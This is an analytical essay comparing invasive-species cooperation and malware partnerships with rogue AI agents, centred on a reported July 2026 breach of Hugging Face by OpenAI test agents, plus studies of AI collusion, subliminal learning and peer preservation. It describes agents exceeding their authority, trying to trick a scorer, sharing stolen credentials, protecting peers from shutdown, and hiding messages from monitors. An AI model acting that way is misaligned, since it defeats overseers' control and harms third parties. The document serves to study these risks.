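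This is invasional interference. A program that patches the security hole it used to get in also creates a kind of biotic resistance, because it makes the computer harder for the next program to enter.

The difference probably comes from how the operators make money. Mirai's operators used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic, so a second program on the same device would compete for its capacity. Emotet's operators earned a fee each time they let somebody else in. If this is right, malware should often help other malware when its operators sell access, and rarely when it uses up the computer's own resources. Researchers could test this by checking how often programs of each kind share a machine and which ones try to remove the others.

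The groups themselves also quarrel. After Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, somebody leaked its internal messages, and the group broke up within months. Even a mistaken association can cause offense. CERT-FR's report on Ryuk quotes a message hidden in malware that researchers had linked to a group called FIN6: "We are not cobalt gang, stop associating us with such skids!" (A "skid" is an unskilled hacker.)

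As with invasive species, a handful of memorable cases on either side can't show whether help or rivalry is more common.

### Partners that people choose

The fig tree in Florida depended on the arrival of one species of wasp, and the malaria parasite in Hawaii needed a mosquito. TrickBot's operators, by contrast, could pay for help, compare suppliers and write a new program if none suited them. Criminals also tend to keep the partners that make them money and drop the rest, so partnerships that last long enough for investigators to describe are likely to be the helpful ones. Invasive species can't choose their partners, and neither could these malware programs, unlike the AI agents that shared information while attacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

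Buying help could lead to acceleration (claim 5), because ransom money can pay for more break-ins. If 100 break-ins cost $200,000 and lead to one ransom of $500,000, again with invented numbers, the gang can afford 250 more. But this can't continue for long without more networks to break into, skilled people to carry out the attacks and victims willing to pay. A rise in attacks wouldn't prove that this feedback was responsible, because it could also come from more criminals sending more email, the malware version of colonization pressure.

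Defenders against malware also plan and cooperate, unlike the crabs on Christmas Island, which can't warn crabs elsewhere about the ants. After the Emotet takedown, the FBI alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to compromised servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Dutch police found a database of email addresses and passwords that Emotet had stolen, and set up a website where people could check whether theirs were in it.

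Relying on one supplier also exposes all of its customers to that supplier's mistakes. In 2020, somebody discovered that Emotet's operators used the same password on every website they had hijacked to distribute the program, and used it to replace the malware with harmless GIFs. For several days, this affected about a quarter of Emotet's download links.

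## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: AI agents that shared information

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task without a person directing each step. Emotet and TrickBot helped each other only because people arranged it, whereas OpenAI meant each of its agents to work alone. Even so, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

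Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on August 26. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI.

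The outside researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught several mistakes in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks a model to exploit a specific software flaw. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7.

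The next day, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It left a note on an internal service that the other agents could reach, asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the service.

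Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they got the answer and fail them for cheating. Much of the later work on the board went into tricking this program. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published by Redwood, describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that work.

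On July 10, an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. Early the next day, the same agent obtained data from the company's servers, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Early on July 12, many of them stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

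### What the agents gave each other

The agents shared credentials, programs, research notes and warnings about failed experiments, and they divided up the work. About ten hours after the first note, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 joined the board. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, and the new agent's written reasoning shows that it skipped a check because PHASEONE10841 had already done it. The new agent later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the new agent.

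Some agents helped the group to their own disadvantage, volunteering to submit early or to risk crashing their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so the agent itself couldn't use what it learned about the scorer. METR found a few explicit trades, but agents mostly helped without asking for anything back, whereas Emotet's operators charged a fee.

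### Did later agents do better?

Later agents used information that earlier ones had left. Hundreds joined the attack after one agent found a way in and another posted instructions for repeating it. According to OpenAI, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol also took a credential from the board and used it to read ten rows of protected data.

The clearest example came on July 19, after the attack had ended. In a separate test, agents running a third OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on an internal system, and used them to regain administrator access. This resembles a secondary invasion, because the first group's changes outlasted it and helped a different model. The later agents may not have needed this help, since OpenAI says other agents gained deep access to its systems that day by another route.

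It is much less clear that working together brought the agents closer to their goal. METR thinks they reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone, but says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped rather than distracted them. By July 13, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

They didn't need one, because OpenAI's scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat. They could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had worked out in the first few hours. The agents had used the board to spread a false belief along with useful information, and hundreds of them spent days on a problem that didn't exist. An agent that knew the shortcut but had never heard of the supposed check would have scored higher.

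The agents also interfered with each other. One accidentally impersonated another, some ignored requests to wait, and a risky experiment apparently ended several runs. On July 4, heavy traffic from an earlier group of agents made the internal service unavailable, so OpenAI investigated and replaced it. The replacement erased the board those agents had been using.

A direct test would give the same tasks to agents with and without a shared board, then compare how many solved them and how many attacked outside systems. METR couldn't run this test because it had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the attack.

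### Why the agents attacked

METR looked for the agents' motives in the reasoning that they wrote down as they worked, which may not fully explain what they did. It had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Many gave more than one:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
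| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more, but both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test rather than harm Hugging Face. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira likewise said in Fortune (2026) the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

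Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few held back. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried. The agents were rogue in the ordinary sense of acting outside their authority and beyond anyone's effective control, even though they were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them.

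### One colony rather than many species

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI had built for internal use, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them came from OpenAI and were taking the same test, and some had the same task.

Help among copies is more like cooperation within an ant colony than like one species helping another. When a yellow crazy ant leads others to honeydew, a biologist counts them all as one invader. The ants' partnership with scale insects is different because the two are separate species with different needs, and one could have reached Christmas Island without the other. The 1,200 agents were closer to one large population of a single invader, with a second invader living among it.

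Worker ants usually leave no offspring, but they may die defending their colony because this helps relatives that carry many of the same genes. Copies of a model share all their learned parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so if training gives the model a tendency to make sacrifices for the group, every copy has it.

Copies of the same model may also understand each other's messages unusually well. METR noticed that agents often made sense of cryptic messages immediately, and suggested this might be because they were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. A model from another company might find the same messages harder to understand.

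The comparison with ants is limited because ants evolved to cooperate, while OpenAI had trained its research model to work with other agents. OpenAI thinks that this training, which used an official communication tool, led agents to improvise other channels. They were already leaving each other notes during training in May, and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI erased the earlier board on July 6, but this didn't change the model, and agents built a new board within three days.

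The attack therefore provides little evidence about help between separate AI systems. If the attackers had helped each other at random, fewer than 10% of the helping pairs would have included both models. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that used a credential from the board probably benefited from the research model's work, which would support claim 1 in the first section, that one invader benefits an individual of another. But both models came from the same developer, so the experiments in the next section, which put models from different companies together, are more relevant.

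The board's rapid growth isn't good evidence of acceleration (claim 5) either, because OpenAI launched further batches of agents on July 10 and 11. This meant more agents could join, much as busier shipping brings more species to a port.

### Other incidents in 2026

Two other incidents came closer to involving separate systems. In one, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Malware like this could give a second intruder a way in, as Emotet did for TrickBot, but that intruder would have to find the malware and know how to use it.

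On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A chatbot can answer a question without being rogue itself, so its role would be more like that of a native bird that spreads an introduced plant's seeds than that of a second invasive species.

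*UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorized actions in British government tests, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Separately built systems would be helping each other only if one company's agents used what another's had left behind.

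More incidents have come to light since then. California sued OpenAI on November 16, citing at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These numbers don't show that one incident leads to another, because companies are running more agents and searching old records more thoroughly.

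People may also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the U.S. aviation regulator in November, an American official repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might have caused them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

### How the attack made the next one harder

On July 20, OpenAI stopped the test, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 25, it had halted all training and use of the main research model, which had carried out most of the attack, and of models derived from it.

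OpenAI also isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded the use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and alert staff. It estimates that these monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

The response also spread beyond OpenAI. The company told JFrog, the software's developer, about the flaws its agents had exploited and helped test the fixes. Several American banks began limiting what their own agents can access and how long they can run, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). This is a kind of biotic resistance, in which one intrusion leads defenders elsewhere to make the next one harder.

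But defenders don't always respond in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On June 27, for example, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. The repairs in early July closed one route to the internet, but agents found another within days.

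Problems continued after the August reports. After the chatbot incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. In November, it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that the agent never ran them.

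These incidents show that the new controls are incomplete, though the controls may have made successful attacks rarer. To find out, researchers would need to know how many agents ran, how many tried to get past their restrictions and how many succeeded, before and after the changes. OpenAI has begun a pilot program that gives METR and three other organizations access to some of its models and monitoring systems, which could help them collect these figures. OpenAI can still withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

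## Whether separate rogue AI systems could help one another

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, but a meltdown among rogue AI systems would require systems as separate as ants and scale insects to help one another.

AI systems can be separate because they come from different developers, have different weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), or pursue different goals. These differences don't always go together. For example, two copies of one model can work for rival companies, and models from different companies can both try to pass the same test. Different weights make it harder for systems to understand each other or pick up each other's traits, while different goals give them less reason to help each other.

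The five claims from the first section need only small changes:

1. A rogue system benefits another one, for example by leaving a password where it can find it.
2. The benefit increases the number of copies of the second system running outside human control, or how long they last.
3. The help is mutual.
4. Help links three or more separate systems.
5. The number of rogue systems, or the harm they do, accelerates.

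For AI, the equivalent of colonization pressure is the number of agents that people run. Claim 5 therefore requires a growing share of those agents to escape human control because other rogue systems help them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of failure in groups of AI systems: miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where systems cooperate when people don't want them to. It also describes seven factors that can lead to these failures, including feedback loops and security weaknesses that arise when many agents interact.

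Help between rogue systems could be collusion, but it doesn't have to be. Yellow crazy ants don't kill crabs in order to help snails, and an AI system could make things easier for another without knowing that it exists. Of the five routes below, the middle three need no cooperation:

| Route | Ecological counterpart |
|---|---|
| Deliberate exchange | Ants guard scale insects and drink their honeydew |
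| Using access, tools or stolen weights that another system left | Muskrats live in ponds that beavers have abandoned |
| Exhausting defenders' attention | Ants kill the crabs that would have eaten giant African snails |
| Damaging records and trust | Introduced grasses grow in soil that pines have changed |
| Declining to report or shut down another system | Crabs leave the smallest invasive snails alone |

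### Deliberate exchange

Pricing programs used by competing companies may already cooperate. Hammond and colleagues report that German gas stations widely adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption increased their margins by 28%, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together. These results show that programs working for rivals can benefit each other without anyone arranging it, although these programs weren't rogue, since their owners profited.

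Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would accept an unfair alliance. In two four-player games, they offered a model either a private channel to one other player or secret hints for the two of them, and told it the tool was unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time.

The partner also had to agree, and this stopped many alliances between different models. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. However, a partner's refusal may depend on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools in neutral terms, Claude accepted every offer of the channel and about half the offers of hints.

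Agents can also begin to collude without either one making an offer. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game devised by Shi and colleagues in which two agents complete tasks over ten rounds and check each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rules must reject everything. The partner's work is correct 87% of the time and a correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. Shi and colleagues found that agents began accepting each other's work without the complete log in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

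*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether collusion could spread to a different model. Pairs of agents running the same model played until they were colluding, and then Cahyono replaced one of them with a fresh agent running a different model. The models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. Collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were fresh, the same combinations of models began colluding in only 38 of 90 runs.

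Much of that difference, which looks like an established invader helping a newcomer, arose because the old agent was already accepting unchecked work, so the pair colluded as soon as the newcomer did the same. Cahyono reports a clear increase in the newcomer's own acceptance rate in only one of the six combinations, where Gemini joined a DeepSeek agent and accepted unchecked work 68% of the time instead of 44%. In runs where the reward had stopped and the newcomer was the same model as its partner, the newcomer never accepted unchecked work, although its partner often did. The newcomers seem to have learned to break the rule mainly from the reward.

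People could also nearly end the collusion by changing the agents' rules or training. When Cahyono allowed complete logs, agents that had been colluding accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 checks. Luo and colleagues trained a model to base its verdicts on evidence, which cut collusion from 65% of rounds to 1%. The trained model kept refusing unchecked work even when its untrained partner accepted it.

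Similar models may cooperate more easily. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from the same family were better at making matching choices without communicating. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time. Success rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked, and copies of one model are more likely to share such knowledge than unrelated models are. GPT-4 is an old model, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

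These experiments support claim 1 for deliberate help between different models, but mostly in games that researchers had designed to reward cooperation. A stronger test would be to let agents from different developers find each other in a simulated network and record whether they trade. If they usually ignored, cheated or reported each other, that would count against this route.

### What one system leaves for another

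Access brokers already sell ways into networks, and a rogue AI system could use an opening that another system had left. OpenAI agents did something similar on July 19 when they found old keys, but other OpenAI agents had left those keys. Researchers could test this between separate systems by planting such keys in a simulated network and comparing how far another company's agents get with and without them. Leftover keys would matter little if defenders usually removed them in time, or if later agents got in just as easily without them.

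One system could help another more directly by stealing its weights and copying them to a server outside the developer's control. The copy could keep running after the developer shut down the original, which would satisfy claim 2. But someone would have to supply enough computing power to run it.

A system can also pass on a trait through text that people later use to train another model. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers tell one model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a second model on the rest. The second model often starts naming cats as its favorite animal. The effect would be harmful if it passed on a readiness to deceive people.

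The effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that a student named cats 87% of the time when training could change its weights only in a very restricted way, compared with 3% when training could change them all freely. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the effect to one restricted method, LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that other restrictions, and more training data, also strengthened it.

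For separate systems, it matters whether the teacher and student must share a base model, the model that each starts from before this extra training. The original researchers thought they must. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason: the signal in the numbers depends partly on the internal workings of the particular model that wrote them. Later experiments give mixed results:

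- *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether skill at counting letters could pass from teacher to student. A student with the teacher's base model reached 59.8% accuracy, up from about 27%. A student from a different family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training, although it could reach 80.9% when researchers trained it on the task directly.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for trees and colors could pass through number lists between two small models with different architectures.
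- Feng and colleagues also found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

So transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. A shared evolutionary history may give invasive species a somewhat similar advantage. Preferences can also pass between different models through ordinary written answers, apparently because the answers contain subtle traces that a careful reader can often find.

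Training data could contribute to claim 5 if each affected model in turn wrote training data for others. A developer could make the hidden kind of transfer less likely by training only on text from a different base model, but it would still need to check that text for the traces that readers can find. If such precautions stopped harmful traits from passing between companies' models, this route would work only within families of related models.

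### Overloaded defenders and damaged records

Suppose a security team can check 100 alerts a day. If one rogue system sets off 80 alerts and another sets off 10, the team can check all 90, so the first system does not hide the second. If the first sets off 190 instead, the team can check only half of the 200 alerts and may miss the second system. The first has then helped the second without any contact between them.

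Defenders may cope until their workload passes a threshold, much as native clams in Bodega Harbor limited the gem clam until the natives became scarce. The overload would also have to last long enough for the second system to exploit it. Hammond and colleagues list swarm attacks and cascading security failures among the risks, and either could overload a security team. Researchers could test whether overload helps other intruders by comparing how quickly companies detect unrelated break-ins during a major incident and at other times. Equally fast detection would count against the idea.

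Damaged logs could help another rogue system for longer. Investigators use logs to work out which program did what. If a rogue system deletes or forges some of them, investigators may also miss a second system, or blame it for the wrong things. Once they know that some logs are false, they have to spend time checking the genuine ones too.

The collusion experiments suggest that this could happen less visibly, when two agents approve each other's work without checking it. The record then shows that the work was reviewed, and if a third system depends on those approvals, a fault can pass through all three. Hammond and colleagues use the term "epistemic destabilisation" for AI's wider threat to people's ability to know what is true.

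Independent records would limit the damage. Luo and colleagues suggest signed outputs from the tools that agents use, or logs that agents can add to but not alter. If investigators can reconstruct a second intrusion from records that the first intruder couldn't reach, the first intruder has given the second little help. But if people have to rebuild their records from scratch, the damage may keep helping other rogue systems after the first is gone, as the soil stays changed after the pines are gone.

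### Declining to report or shut down another system

A rogue system would also benefit if the AI that people use to monitor it didn't report it. In a 2026 study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and others, language models sometimes protected other AI agents from shutdown without being instructed to. Song told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the models learned about their relationship with the other agent from documents they read during the task.

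In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, a "critic" agent has to grade a second agent, the peer, or manage a server that holds the peer's weights. In one scenario, an honest grade leads to the peer's shutdown. In another, a company is retiring a server and tells the critic to move only files updated since 2025, which excludes the peer's weights. The critic can inflate the grade, turn off the shutdown mechanism or copy the weights to another server. A record of earlier collaboration gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

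The replication used five models and tested only the kinds of misconduct that had produced statistically significant results in the original experiment. In most scenarios, critics again did more to protect peers with better records. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The precision of these rates is unclear because the text reports 50 runs for each condition, while a table of settings lists 100.

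According to Fortune (2026), the original researchers suggested that the models protected a peer AI because of a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication makes solidarity a less likely explanation. When it replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, the four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

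The study supports claim 1 in simulated workplaces, but the protected agents had performed badly rather than gone rogue. Peers with a poor record of collaboration got less protection, so a hostile stranger might get less help than a trusted colleague. The replication didn't compare peers from the critic's own developer with peers from another. If monitors reported unfamiliar rogue agents as reliably as they reported ordinary malware, peer protection would do little to help separate systems.

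More capable models may not be more protective. Across five Qwen 3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, protection tended to fall as size increased, though not steadily. Protection fell when GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 reasoned for longer, but rose when Gemini 3 Flash did.

### Would systems with different goals cooperate?

Rogue systems with different goals may still benefit from weaker human control, because almost any goal is easier for a system to achieve if nobody can switch it off. A system trying to make money and one trying to prove theorems could therefore both gain from disabling the same monitor.

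A shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. Suppose ten systems would each gain 5 points if a monitor stopped working, but the one that disables it has an expected loss of 20 points because it might get caught. The group would gain 50 points and lose 20, but the system that took the risk would have a net expected loss of 15, so each would rather leave the job to another. Copies with a common goal can avoid this problem, as some agents did in July when they risked their own runs so that others could learn. Separate systems would need some way to share the loss or compensate the one that took the risk.

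They would also need to trust each other to keep their promises. Suppose two systems each gain 3 points per round by cooperating. One can gain 5 by betraying the other, but after that both get only 1 per round. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, cooperation is worthwhile when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A system that expects people to shut it down tomorrow has little reason to keep a promise today.

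Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can readily avoid collusion among question-answering AI systems, even superintelligent ones. He repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In his view, collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles. People could therefore use a varied group of systems to check each other, and make honesty more rewarding than collusion.

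A plot can also be more likely to be exposed when more systems take part. If each system has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that none does is about 90% with two systems and about 36% (0.95²⁰) with 20. But if the systems are copies that all make the same choice, that chance stays at 95% however many there are.

Critics reply that the 5% isn't fixed. If every system gains when all of them cooperate, systems much smarter than people may find ways to make betrayal rare, and it would be rash to assume people could stop them. Neither side has proved its case. Some possible groups of systems would cooperate and others wouldn't, so the answer depends on which systems people build and how they use them.

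The experiments support part of Drexler's argument. One model's refusals blocked most of GPT-4.1's alliances, as should happen in a varied group. But Cahyono's mixed pairs often colluded because the reward encouraged it, so variety alone isn't enough to prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examined differences between AI sellers, including how patient they are and how much data they have. According to Cahyono's summary, collusion survived differences in model size, but adding sellers generally weakened it.

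Drexler's argument also works best while people control which AI systems talk to each other, what they remember and what earns a reward. A system that has already escaped can choose its own partners and keep its own records. His proposal is therefore more useful for preventing AI systems from going rogue together than for predicting what they would do afterward.

### How rogue systems could hinder each other

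Large models need a lot of computing power, so two rogue systems on the same stolen servers would compete for it. Each copy that one system ran would leave less room for copies of the other. Mirai removed competing malware, probably for the same reason. Heavy use by one system could also alert the servers' owner, who might then find both.

Rival systems could also expose each other deliberately, to get rid of a competitor or to earn people's trust. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes proposals to adapt measures that people already use against human collusion, including leniency for participants who report it. Leniency would work on AI systems only if they believed that people would keep the bargain, because a system that expects immediate deletion either way gains nothing by confessing.

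Each incident can also strengthen defenses, as the Hugging Face attack did when it led to pauses in training and tighter controls. The same incident can help one later system and hinder another, depending on when they arrive. Suppose a rogue system leaves openings in 100 networks and defenders close half of the remaining openings each week. A system that arrives after one week finds 50 openings, but one that arrives after five weeks finds about three. If companies elsewhere have also fixed the flaw that the first system exploited by then, the system arriving after five weeks may be worse off than if the first had never attacked.

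Help and interference are therefore likely under different conditions:

| | Help is more likely when | Interference is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | One system produces something another can use, such as access | Both need the same scarce computing power |
| Similarity | They share a base model or a goal | Their goals conflict and they can't easily understand each other |
| Contact | They can keep memories and expect to meet again | They meet briefly or expect to be shut down soon |
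| Rewards | Collusion pays and nobody checks the evidence | People reliably reward honest reports |
| Defenders | Staff are overloaded and leave old openings in place | Companies share warnings and fix flaws quickly |

A condition in one row can make help more likely while a condition in another makes it less likely. For example, two systems with the same base model may understand each other well but compete for the same chips. One system can also use a password that a very different system left behind, even if the two have no interest in cooperating.
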